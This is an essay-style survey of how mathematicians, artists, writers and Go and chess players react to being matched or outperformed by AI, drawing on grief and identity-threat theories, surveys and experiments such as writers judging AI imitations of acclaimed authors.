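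Henry Bradford, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, worried that mathematics would run short of successors. This is more a fear than a loss, and he still hoped for a bright future if mathematicians could agree on a realistic path for young scholars. Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, was much blunter in a talk at Berkeley two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. According to Quanta Magazine, he told some 150 students, postdocs and professors that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. They were so angry that he could not get through a single slide without more questions.

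These losses have different remedies, so it matters which one a person has in mind. Universities could address Bradford's worry by guaranteeing young mathematicians a living and a way to establish themselves, but Hampshire's trouble would remain even if he had tenure.

### What artists and writers mourn

The songwriter Nick Cave made the best-known early protest by an artist in January 2023. A fan had sent him lyrics that ChatGPT wrote in his style, and Cave replied in his newsletter that they were "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". He argued that songs come out of suffering, and that software does not suffer. The lyrics were poor, but better ones would not have answered his objection, which was that they did not come from suffering.

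Alberto, the essayist who still thinks AI writes terrible essays, describes a hypothetical grief that depends on AI becoming good. If what was happening to mathematics were happening to literature, he writes, he "might stop writing altogether and then stop getting out of bed". He also asks why so many people sympathise with artists who want AI to do the laundry and leave them the art, yet expect mathematicians to welcome any truth from any source. Lazić draws the same parallel in his list of principles, *Where I stand on AI*. He writes that "Art is not art unless created by humans" and says the same of mathematics.

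Visual artists often have something more concrete to mourn. An illustrator may have spent decades developing a style that strangers can now request by typing her name, as they did with Greg Rutkowski's in 2022. Lost income is easier to measure. The product photographer who lost $2,000-a-day work to AI pictures may also have lost the part of life that the money paid for. People who lose commissions may not call the loss grief, and a new client could make up for much of it.

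Some artists have also lost trust in each other. In Jiang's survey, some illustrators had been falsely accused of using AI, and some recorded themselves at work to prove they weren't using it. They still had their online groups and conventions, but a good picture could now arouse suspicion there. This may be the closest that artists come to Boss's ambiguous loss.

### Grief and grievance

People who grieve have lost something, while people with a grievance believe that a person or company has wronged them. The two often occur together, and Thompson acknowledges that some of the weeping mathematicians feel "cheated and mistreated" as well as bereaved.

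One way to separate grief from grievance is to imagine that the AI companies had asked permission, paid for what they used, given credit and released their results at a pace people could cope with. Any pain that would remain is grief, and the rest is grievance. In a post on 2 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) more or less applied this test, writing that a mass release of solved problems would be fine if a company offered it with some humility, as a gift, and admitted that it needed help to make sense of them. That makes the complaint mainly a grievance. Hampshire, by contrast, writes: "Forget about accuracy or even attribution." Better behaviour by the companies would not help him, although near the end of his essay he also makes an accusation when he asks whether it is evil to deprive future generations of discovery.

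People can also have a grievance without any grief. Marco Gualtieri of the University of Toronto begins *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026) by praising language models for letting mathematicians hold a dialogue with their entire literature. He then accuses the leading US companies of preying on the institutions that made the models possible and of trying to privatise scientific research. Buzzard is another example. *Reseña de «To grieve, or not to grieve? (Mathematics and AI)»* (Alonso, 2026), a Spanish summary of Buzzard's essay, reports that he accused OpenAI of a kind of censorship for keeping its discoveries secret while scientists wasted time on problems it had already solved.

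Five days after that essay, OpenAI published its results, and other mathematicians were furious that it had published them. Henry Wilton complained on Proofs and Prompts that the community had no time to prepare for such a flood. He and Buzzard could both be sad without contradicting each other. But a grievance implies that somebody should have acted differently, so their grievances conflict unless a slower release would have satisfied both.

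### Training without consent

Wilton criticised OpenAI for leaving authors' names off its papers, which he took to imply that mathematics was no longer a human activity, and for not submitting the papers to journals. He also accused it of keeping quiet about its failures, though figures published in October partly answer that charge. He called it a "basic financial injustice" that OpenAI's valuable models had learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made free for everyone to read.

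The last charge sounds much like the artists' main complaint. In January 2023, the visual artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued the companies behind several image generators, accusing them of using billions of pictures from the web without permission. Large majorities of novelists and other creative workers say in surveys that companies should ask first. In both professions, companies trained models on people's work without asking them, and the models now compete with them. There is little doubt that the training material mattered. *Mathematics and AI*, a web page at the University of Oxford, says "a key ingredient" of the models' success is that they have "ingested the entire corpus" of past mathematics.

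But mathematicians had shared their papers freely. They want other people to use their theorems, ask only for credit, and would not feel robbed by a student who read everything in the field and then proved something new. So Wilton's complaint must be that OpenAI turned freely shared work into a private product and gave back too little, in badly written papers without named authors, and not only that it read mathematicians' papers. His other charges support this interpretation, since they all concern what OpenAI owes the community in return.

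Artists and novelists, by contrast, usually sell their work or control how others may copy it. Their complaint would stand even if the model were useless, because the company would still have made the copies. It also has a fairly clear remedy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Wilton has no obvious equivalent remedy, because mathematicians never charged people to read their proofs.

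The two professions also differ in what AI companies use up. Wilton regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians created over decades or centuries, and once a problem is solved, nobody else can be the first to solve it. An image generator doesn't use up existing pictures, though artists may lose buyers because of it.

Compensation can settle a grievance without easing the grief. A $3,000 cheque would not have changed Cave's mind about the lyrics. An illustrator who loses her commissions to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures has no complaint about consent, but she has lost as much as if the pictures had been stolen.

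### Hard cases

The PhD student with the lemma has no obvious grievance, since nobody took the student's work or broke a promise, and the student chose to ask ChatGPT. It is less clear whether the student lost anything, because the thesis is now one lemma closer to completion. If a supervisor had proved the lemma in five minutes, the student might have felt slow for an afternoon. But supervisors are busy and students expect to catch up with them eventually, whereas ChatGPT is available for every later lemma too. The student may have lost the expectation of being useful in future, which fits the idea of grief as a loss of life possibilities. A single bad afternoon does not show that this has happened, so it would be worth asking the student again a few months later.

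Dana Moshkovitz seems at first to have lost much more, but her messages about it don't read much like mourning. Her husband, Aaronson, writes in *Shtetl-Optimized* that she had been working towards a proof of the unique games conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximate answer is out of practical reach. A proof was among OpenAI's October manuscripts, and their nine-year-old son told her that she had "got *cooked*". In her messages that night, she complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help, but she was fascinated by its "alien" methods and still suspected that a more natural proof existed. She also imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas. Someone who knew only the facts would have expected her to grieve, which is a good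 reason to ask people what they feel before deciding for them.

Tristan Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes proof is mostly a grievance. Cutts (2026), in *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game*, reports that Buckmaster's September statement implied that the company might have tried to play down the role of his colleague at Anthropic. If Buckmaster is right, he deserves credit, which people can still give him. He also kept working on the problem and had a stronger result by November.

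Sometimes the loss is real but the blame is misplaced. A petition that mathematicians circulated in September said that people working on the same result as an AI might be "forced" to abandon their projects, whatever insights they would have found. In *Only Anatevka* (2026), Ethan Sussman, a postdoc at Northwestern University, asks, "Forced by whom?" No AI company can stop anyone from finishing a proof. Mathematicians themselves reward whoever is first, though they say they value understanding most. Sussman concludes that they are blaming the companies for something they should fix themselves. He is right that mathematicians made the rules, but a postdoc who needs a job next year can't change them alone, and a company that knows the rules also knows whom its announcements will hurt.

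The Association for Human Mathematics gave another example when it condemned OpenAI's October release. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote, and people on social media mocked the sentence. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy saying such a thing to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. The sentence makes more sense as an expression of loss by people who had wanted to do the work themselves than as a grievance, since nobody needs permission to prove a theorem.

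### Treating an argument as a symptom

People who oppose AI in mathematics have good reason to be suspicious of the word "grief". If Lazić is merely in the anger stage, his colleagues can wait for his anger to pass instead of answering him. The last stage is acceptance, which leaves no place for a person who has thought carefully about AI and still objects to it. SvenGeier (2026) shared a passage from an essay in Noema magazine that sorts responses to AI into such stages, ending with "hopefully finally AI acceptance", and predicts that people will look back on today's conversations as "puerile".

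Lazić is angry, but he also has arguments. In *Where I Stand on AI* (2026), he imagines a professor who gives a student a problem, tidies up the student's solution and publishes it under the professor's name alone as "student generated, professor verified". He asks how this differs from putting one's name on a proof that AI produced. He anticipates the answer that the student has a claim to credit and the software does not, and replies that the people who say so also describe their papers as "conversations" with AI. Readers may find this reply unconvincing, but for reasons unrelated to his anger.

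"Bargaining" is an equally misleading description of the advisory group. Dying patients who bargain, often with God, ask for something that nobody around them can provide, whereas the advisory group asked companies for things they could do, such as releasing their results responsibly. Aaronson writes on his blog that OpenAI published its October manuscripts at the group's recommendation.

Reingold dislikes what he calls bargaining because he thinks small changes to journals, or a pause by the companies, would not save the profession from a complete transformation. He also objects that mathematicians can't suddenly pretend that proving theorems was never the point. Buzzard disagrees with the charge of moving the goalposts, since experts have known for decades that prize-winning results also bring new understanding. They can argue about this without deciding who is in which stage of grief.

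In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the Fields medallists' September protest without attributing it to grief. He predicted that their objections "will not age well". He agreed that understanding is the true value of mathematics, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. For instance, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen works for an AI company, but attributing his view to his job would be as poor an answer as attributing the medallists' objections to grief.

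Calling someone's reaction grief can also be kind. Alberto uses the word to defend mathematicians from mockery, and says their grief would be valid even if the benefits of AI outweighed it. That seems right, because grief is good evidence of what a person valued, though it can't show that everyone else should give up a proof or a medicine to preserve what that person valued.

In August, in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin granted that models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks and that problems with urgent applications would benefit. He then asked whether the rest of mathematics needed a rapid spread of AI-generated proofs. In October, after OpenAI's release, he told an interviewer that he had cried so hard on the Tuesday night that he woke his daughter. He had made his argument more than a month before that night, and his feeling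 of loss doesn't change the answer it needs.

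## What does being out-performed do to a professional's sense of self?

More than a month before the night he cried, Hugo Duminil-Copin calmly conceded that models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks. So a professional can admit to being worse than a machine and, at least for a while, carry on as before. Much of the distress people report about AI is about their jobs, rivals or reputations rather than about being out-performed. Asking people only whether they feel threatened doesn't distinguish between these sources of distress.

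### Four fears

People who feel threatened by generative AI may fear being worse than it, being replaced by it, losing to a colleague who uses it, or being suspected of using it.

| Fear | An illustrator | A postdoc in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Being worse than the machine | A generator paints more convincing dragons than she does | A model proves the lemma she has been stuck on since spring |
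| Being replaced | Her publisher stops commissioning covers | Her department buys computing time and lets her contract end |
| Losing to a colleague who uses AI | A rival shows the client twelve sketches while she is on her third | Someone down the corridor posts her theorem first, with a model's help |
| Coming under suspicion | A convention organiser doubts that she drew her own prints | A referee assumes that a model wrote her proof |

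Artists can fear being replaced by AI without thinking it out-performs them. In a survey by Jiang and colleagues, 80% of the visual artists believed they were competing with generative AI, but many had a low opinion of its work. One comic artist was demoralised largely because AI images "look like crap" and part of the public doesn't seem to care. Getting even better at drawing would not ease this artist's fear of being replaced by something worse.

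Losing to a colleague who uses AI is weak evidence about a professional's talent, because she could have used the same tools. She may mostly regret not having asked the model first. Artists who have never opened an image generator can still be suspected of using one, which is why some record themselves at work. This suspicion gets worse as the software improves, because its pictures have fewer visible mistakes to distinguish them from an artist's own.

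### Three kinds of harm

*Under Threat* (Petriglieri, 2011) defines identity threat as an experience that a person takes as a sign of possible harm to the value, meanings or enactment of an identity. Value is how highly the person and others regard the identity, meanings are what the person associates with it, and enactment is the person's ability to keep living it.

An illustrator's professional identity loses value if her friends start asking why anybody would pay for a drawing. Its meanings change if her job becomes correcting a generator's pictures, and she can no longer enact it if nobody gives her work. The postdoc's identity loses value when her relatives hear that AI has "solved" mathematics. Its meanings change if her job becomes explaining a machine's proofs, and she can no longer enact it when she can't find another contract.

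These harms need different remedies. A guaranteed salary for proof digestion would let the postdoc remain a mathematician, but it might change what being a mathematician means to her. This could be one reason more than half of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey would rather leave than only digest proofs.

The threat also depends on how a person interprets the event. Kevin Buzzard lost a race he had spent years on and still woke up excited every morning. Someone whose identity depended on finishing first might have seen the same news as a disaster.

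Petriglieri's theory predicts two broad kinds of response. People may protect the identity as it is:

- They can criticise the source of the threat (she calls this derogation), as when an illustrator says that AI pictures are soulless.
- They can conceal the identity, for example by telling strangers at a party that they "work in design".
- They can stress what is good about it, such as the pleasure of owning something handmade.

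Professionals may instead change their professional identity. They can give it up, as one costume designer in Jiang's survey was preparing to do by applying for a PhD outside art. They can change its meaning, for instance by deciding that mathematics was always about understanding rather than finding proofs first. Or they can make it less important, for instance by treating illustration as a job like any other.

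The theory has some support. *Exploring the social identity threat response framework* collected accounts of identity threats from 224 people and analysed 84 of the accounts in depth. They broadly fitted the theory, but some people ignored the threat, asked for help or took constructive action. People reacted to harm that had already happened much as they did to harm they feared. An illustrator who has lost her clients may therefore behave much like one who expects to lose them.

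As with talk of grief, calling a complaint identity protection doesn't answer it.

Skilled people may be especially vulnerable. *Under threat* (2021) argues that a threat to people's occupational identity causes negative emotions and leads them to seek feedback from others, and that the emotional effect is stronger in people who are confident in their performance.

Researchers have since developed questionnaires that separately measure threats to an identity's value, meanings and enactment. The *Supplement to "When 'Who I Am' Is Under Threat"* lists versions for teachers' work identities, pregnant women's identities as leaders and LGBTQ identities at work. A version for illustrators or mathematicians would be more informative than another question about whether they like AI.

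### Can a machine be close?

In the psychologist Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model, whether another person's success hurts or delights us depends on how much better they did, how close we are to them, and how relevant the task is to our idea of ourselves. Closeness includes friendship, kinship, and similarity in age or background.

When someone outperforms us at a task central to who we are, we compare ourselves with them. Tesser and Millar (1988) explain in *Some effective consequences of social comparison and reflection processes* that the closer that person is to us, the greater the threat. When the task isn't central, closeness instead lets us enjoy the reflected glory. A violinist may suffer when her sister wins a violin competition but boast about her sister's win at tennis.

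A person can reduce the threat of being out-performed by growing apart from the person who does better, by caring less about the task, or by narrowing the gap in performance, whether through practice or sabotage. In 1980 Tesser and Jonathan Smith had men give clues in a word-guessing game to a friend and to strangers. When the men believed the game measured important abilities, they tended to give their friends harder clues than they gave strangers. When they believed it was only a game, they helped their friends more than strangers.

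In this model, an illustrator suffers more when her best friend from art school wins a commission than when a famous painter does. A postdoc in mathematics can admire a Fields medallist twice her age but may find it hard to congratulate the postdoc at the next desk.

Being out-performed by a machine ought to hurt an artist less than being out-performed by a friend, because a machine has no age or art school to compare with her own. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, which concerns journalism students, notes that the effect of a comparison depends partly on how much people think they can learn about themselves from it. A sprinter doesn't feel slow beside a motorbike, because its speed has no bearing on how well she runs.

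The best evidence on this point supports the model. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people who imagined losing their jobs to robots or software felt less threat to the self, but more threat to their economic future, than those who imagined losing them to another person. According to W24 (2019), the research included 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. The threat to the self was lower even when the replacement was another employee who would rely on technology such as AI.

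This suggests that fear of the machine and fear for one's job can move in opposite directions. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, concluded that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than a boost to their self-esteem (Technical University of Munich, 2019). That is sensible advice for someone who mainly wants a wage, but an illustrator who retrains as a nurse to earn a living gives up the identity she wanted to keep.

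The participants were imagining a job loss, before generative AI could imitate anyone's style. Today's models may be more similar and more familiar to professionals than those robots were. A model that imitates Greg Rutkowski's style resembles him as a painter more than most of his friends do. A postdoc may discuss her problem with ChatGPT every day but with her supervisor only once a fortnight. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with professionals who know the models this well, so it is unclear whether losing to AI still hurts them less than losing to a person.

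Tesser's model may also help explain why so many artists use AI without liking it. In *Self-evaluation maintenance and the motivation to interact*, Yinon, Bizman and Yagil distinguished wanting someone's company from wanting their practical help. They predicted that when a task matters to people, they will prefer the company of someone about as good at it as they are, but that they will want a better performer's help whether or not the task matters. They set out to test this on high school students with an intelligence test. An illustrator who asks a chatbot for marketing advice, then complains about the chatbot to her friends that evening, would fit the prediction.

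### Writers who preferred the machine's prose

The closest thing to a direct test of being out-performed is the experiment in which writers and AI models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) later asked the writers how they felt about the result.

The 28 writers were nearly all current or recent students on leading American creative writing courses, and several had publishing contracts or major fellowships. Each chose an author, read 20 excerpts and wrote a passage of 200 to 450 words in that author's style, with no time limit, for $75. The models received the same instructions. Three writers judged each pair of passages blind, and none judged their own work.

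They preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of 150 pairs when the AI was given ordinary prompts, but preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of 90 pairs after the extra training on the authors' books. They preferred the AI passage for faithfulness to style in 28% of pairs before that training and 81.1% after it.

A few weeks later, 21 of the writers gave interviews of about an hour. Beforehand, each received a list of 15 pairs of passages. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to another person's.

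One writer was "pretty horrified" at failing to recognise AI prose. Another had been confident that they had captured the essayist Roxane Gay's style, but now had "doubts about my own grasp over language". A third returned to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" One was more disappointed that they had chosen the AI passage than that other people had, because "you want to always be picking the person".

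That last reaction suggests that writers can lose trust in their own judgement, a harm that the four fears leave out. These writers also teach, edit and review one another, so they value their judgement as well as their prose. A novelist who writes less well than a machine may still trust her own taste, but these writers had relied on their taste and chosen the machine's writing.

The writers coped in ways that both theories would predict. Some attributed the result to the enormous amount of text a model learns from, which makes it less like a fellow writer and so, in Tesser's terms, less close. Others changed what writing meant to them. One said that writing was "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", and that AI takes away what the process gives a writer. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe an "identity crisis around expertise", but some of the writers seem to have resolved it within an hour.

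The list of pairs shown to the writers probably made the interviews gloomier. Across both rounds, the expert judges preferred the human passage in roughly two thirds of the 240 pairs, but each writer saw 15 in which the AI passage had won. The researchers also asked directly whether the discovery had affected the writers' confidence in their judgement, which may have suggested to them that it should have. These writers also don't imitate Roxane Gay for a living, and a writer could lose at that and still be the best at writing in their own style.

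The interviews also can't show whether losing to a machine feels different from losing to a person, because every writer had lost to a machine. Many would presumably have been upset to learn that judges had preferred other people's passages to theirs ten times. The researchers could have tested for a difference by telling half the writers, falsely and only for a few minutes, that the winning passages came from students on another course. If those writers had been just as shaken, it would have mattered little that the winner was a machine.

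### What working with AI does to motivation and confidence

Most other experiments study people who work with AI rather than lose to it. A team led by Suqing Wu ran four of these experiments with more than 3,500 people and describes them in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, a reprinted magazine article. Participants wrote emails, Facebook posts or performance reviews, either alone or with generative AI. Then they all did a different task alone.

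AI made the first piece of work better. But on the second task, intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) was on average 11% lower among people who had just used AI, and boredom was 20% higher. Those who had worked alone throughout changed little. The team attributes this to AI taking over the most demanding part of a task, which is often also the most interesting, so that working alone afterwards feels dull.

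These effects appeared within a single sitting, and the tasks were office chores such as performance reviews, which few people define themselves by. The effects could be stronger for a novelist, who has more interest in her work to lose, or weaker, because one dull afternoon doesn't end her interest in her book.

A longer experiment suggests that the loss of control matters more than the quality of the AI's output. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote two 1,000-word stories on consecutive days, with up to 105 minutes for each. They wrote the first without AI and the second with ChatGPT 3.5, which they were randomly assigned to use in one of three ways. One group let the AI do everything from the idea to the final edit and could only accept or reject the results. Another group came up with the idea and outline and left the drafting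 and editing to the AI. The third group worked with the AI throughout.

The students who could only accept or reject were the least satisfied, and their stories were also worse. The change in their quality ratings from the first day to the second was 0.43 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than for the group that worked with AI throughout. So they can't have been unhappy because AI had outperformed them. They had spent an afternoon approving mediocre stories after being told not to add their own ideas.

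The experiment also hints at what talented people may lose. On the first day, students who scored higher on a test of verbal creativity wrote slightly better stories. On the second day, when the students had AI, the researchers found no such link. Chen and colleagues found something similar among illustrators. If a skill no longer visibly improves the result, the person who has it gets less confirmation of their ability.

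Passive use seems to harm working people too. According to Penn State, a 2026 study of about 270 professionals recruited through an online platform found that copying and pasting AI answers could make them doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. The participants worked in fields such as human resources, and the study again compares ways of using AI, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who refuses to use it and falls behind.

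*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) comes closer to artists' concerns. It compared how people felt about creative work they had made alone and with AI. When they used AI, they felt less authentic and less connected to the work, enjoyed it less, and were less motivated to do it for its own sake. They also felt more guilt and shame, and rated the work as less creative. Losing a fair contest doesn't normally cause guilt, so these people may have felt that they were claiming credit for something they hadn't done, or they may have absorbed the stigma that surrounds AI art.

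AI doesn't always lower people's confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a randomised experiment on making decisions with AI advice, participants' self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect could last after the AI was no longer involved. For most participants, this made self-confidence a worse guide to how often they were right. A postdoc who works with a model that always sounds certain might become too sure of herself, which is the opposite of what the writers described.

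Beginners can gain confidence for better reasons. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) followed students who were new to producing music. One said that without AI they "never would have made a song", and another thought that music could become a hobby. The Tesser model can explain this. Making music was not yet central to these students' sense of self, so a machine that did it better threatened them very little and gave them something to be proud of. The same software might affect a composer very differently.

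### Professionals after a year

Software engineers have used generative AI at work for longer and more intensively than most artists or mathematicians, so their experience gives some idea of the effects of prolonged use. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and expected staff to rate themselves on an AI maturity scale.

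The interviewees worried about their responsibility for code that AI had written. They found their work less satisfying and in some ways more tiring, and they were uncertain about the future. They also said that AI had disrupted their sense of themselves as people who practise a craft. Some responded by deliberately keeping up their skills, some redefined their role, and others resigned themselves to the change. Yet the researchers found little evidence that they opposed AI. Heavy and light users both described these problems, so dislike of the software doesn't explain them.

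An interview study at one company can show that such experiences exist, but not how common they are. This company was also pushing its staff hard, and the researchers think the pressure made the experiences worse. The same software might trouble people less if nobody were measuring how much they used it.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, respondents reported that when they programmed with AI they talked to colleagues less, reached deep focus less often and felt less in control of the code. The differences were larger for more experienced engineers, who have had longer to build an identity on writing code by hand but also have more old habits to miss. The researchers say that preconceptions about AI may have shaped the answers.

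Fear for one's job comes up among scientists even when nobody asks about it. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) is based on interviews in 2025 with more than 60 young researchers in six countries. None of the more than 50 questions was directly about job security, but the researchers brought it up when answering questions about AI. They saw AI as both very promising and a serious challenge. The interviewers used an AI tool for the first analysis of the interviews and judged its report highly plausible.

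### Haven't there always been better people?

A common reply is that artists and mathematicians have always lived among people who are better than they are. Almost every mathematician knows that Terence Tao is stronger, and almost every illustrator can name a dozen people who draw better. They got over it, usually by about the age of 20, and went on to have happy careers. By this reasoning, one more superior practitioner shouldn't matter, especially one that isn't a person.

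A good answer to the fear of being worse than AI is that very few professionals can have based their identity on being the best in the world, because almost all of them were already worse than someone else. The research on job replacement also suggests that being outperformed by a machine should hurt less than being outperformed by a colleague.

The best professionals are scarce, which leaves paid work for others. Suppose publishers need 500 fantasy covers a year and the finest illustrator can paint only 20. Less skilled illustrators are paid to paint the other 480. An image generator can produce all 500, each at the same low price, though publishers might not accept them.

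Mathematics has worked much the same way. Tao can think about only a few problems at once, so he leaves thousands to others, including many he could probably solve. A postdoc could be the five-thousandth best mathematician in the world and still be the only person working on her problem. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems in one project. The model may have moved the postdoc down only one place in the ranking, but she can no longer count on everyone better than her being busy with other problems.

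A better colleague also tends to discourage people only temporarily. Students expect to improve, and sometimes they overtake their teachers. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, people realise that a robot's advantage may be permanent and see this as a sign that their skills are becoming obsolete. In mathematics, the gap has widened within months, faster than anyone can learn.

Giving all postdocs the same model would not change how they rank against each other, so none would need to feel inferior to the rest, but in practice their access is unequal. seewoo5, the PhD student who told others in March not to worry too much, pointed out that the $200-a-month versions were much better than the free ones and that only company employees could use some models. Clients have access too, so they can now try a job themselves before they call an illustrator.

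seewoo5 had some practical advice for a student whose thesis problem AI solves. The student should learn from the solution and move to a harder problem, and keep doing so until AI fails. This works only if some problem is too hard for the model and still within the student's reach. The experts who know a field best can probably find one for longest, while a second-year student may already have none.

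In the same essay, seewoo5 offers a better defence by distinguishing mathematicians from Go players. Competition is not the main interest in mathematics, at least for seewoo5, who wants to understand the subject. seewoo5 had therefore rarely used the models on the questions that mattered most, preferring to train by working on them alone. A student still learns by working on a theorem that a machine has proved first. But she may miss out on a job if the hiring committee compares her with someone who let the machine do the work and has three times as many papers.

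## What happened to Go and chess players after machines beat them?

Machines have been able to beat the best chess players since 1997 and the best Go players since 2016. Optimists about generative AI point out that people still play and watch both games, while pessimists quote Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a machine and later retired.

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov hinted that a person had helped the machine and demanded a rematch, which IBM refused. He stayed at the top of the world rankings until he retired in 2005.

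Go seemed safe for longer because it has far too many possible games for a computer to win by searching as Deep Blue did. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go Magic's *Chapter 1*, a player's memoir of the period, recalls that every Go player was sure Lee would beat Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. The exceptions were the program's makers and Fan Hui, the European champion, whom it had already beaten decisively. Lee later wrote on Google's blog that he had expected "an easy victory", but he lost four of the five games. In May 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost all three games against a stronger version.

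### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, with 18 international and 32 domestic titles (American Go E-Journal, 2019). He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one again, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He attributed his one win against the program, in 2016, to a bug.

Unlike most professionals, Lee was used to being the best. But AlphaGo was probably not his only reason for leaving. Younger players had overtaken him by 2019, and he had quarrelled with the Korean players' association over the money it took from winnings. On a television show in 2020, he said more cautiously that AlphaGo had "influenced" his decision, according to Asia Business Daily.

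Since then he has talked less about his rank and more about the game. In 2024 he told the New York Times that people used to be in awe of originality, but that much of that had disappeared since AI arrived. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, which reports the interview, adds that he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing. In February 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art. "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he said, in a passage towforce (2026) posted on a chess forum.

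Lee may be partly reinterpreting a decision he made years ago. But if the later explanation is right, winning more games against people would not have helped him. He now teaches at a Korean university, where he appeared in May 2026 with Lee Chang-ho, an older champion. Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* reports their message that AI can answer faster, but people must decide what to ask and make the answers their own.

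### How professionals play now

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, starts each morning with KataGo, a free Go program that marks its suggested move with a blue spot. Michelle Kim described this routine in the same MIT Technology Review feature, reprinted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). She found that professionals can hardly compete without AI, and that they train to try to reproduce its moves, including ones they don't understand. Some players told her that the game had lost its creativity, while others still saw room for invention. Kim also credits AI with giving more people access to good training and thereby helping more women climb the rankings.

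*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games between 1950 and 2021 to find out whether professionals have become better players. For each move, the study used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. It rated a decision as better when the player's move lost less compared with KataGo's. For example, if KataGo's move gave a 54% chance of winning and the player's gave 50%, the player had lost four percentage points.

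Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also more often played moves that nobody had made in the same situation in an earlier recorded game, and these new moves came to be associated with better play.

A move that a player copies from KataGo counts as new the first time it appears in a human game, so the rise in novelty doesn't show whether players thought of the moves themselves. Players could also have moved away from past habits while becoming more alike. But copying can't explain all of the improvement in play, because only about 40% of it came from moves that players could have memorised from AI. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's choice. Studying with AI seems to have taught professionals something they could use on their own, although a comparison of play before and after AlphaGo can't rule out other causes.

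*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study with a similar measure, found that players improved once they could see how a program evaluated its options, but not when they could see only its moves. This suggests that experts learn much more from a machine's answers when they can also see some of the reasoning, which is encouraging for proof digestion but less so for a proof of 17 million lines that nobody can yet explain.

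Shin Jin-seo's own play shows both the copying and its limits. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that he chooses the same move as AI more than 37% of the time. That is enough to have earned him the nickname "Shintelligence", yet he still departs from the program in most positions. (Several moves may be almost equally good, so a different move needn't be an original one.)

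In 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which let him put two stones on the board before the machine's first move. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Lantz, in *go lives*, interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse about the match. Morse values the handicap at about 18 points and says that another program, FineArt, beats professionals roughly nine times in ten when it gives them the same handicap.

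In the second game KataGo began a long, complicated sequence in one corner, and its human opponent played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. The result shows that a player can learn a great deal from a machine he has no hope of beating on equal terms, and that Go fans still find this exciting. It doesn't mean that people are catching up. Morse warns that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make the program aggressive in handicap games, and says they may turn them up next year.

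### What became of the games

Chess has more players than ever. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. That figure doesn't count individual players, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many of the newcomers, so chess programs, known as engines, don't explain all of the growth. But they evidently didn't put people off. They even help spectators, because a broadcast can show the engine's evaluation after every move, so amateurs can see when a grandmaster has blundered.

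Grandmasters use engines to prepare their openings, and may play the first 15 or 20 moves from memory. Some dislike this. In the 2018 world championship match, all 12 games at the normal, slow pace were draws. Magnus Carlsen, who won that match in faster tie-break games, has since promoted a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row before each game, which makes most memorised openings useless. Bobby Fischer had proposed this version in 1996, before Deep Blue's victory, so players were already tired of memorising, and engines made the problem worse.

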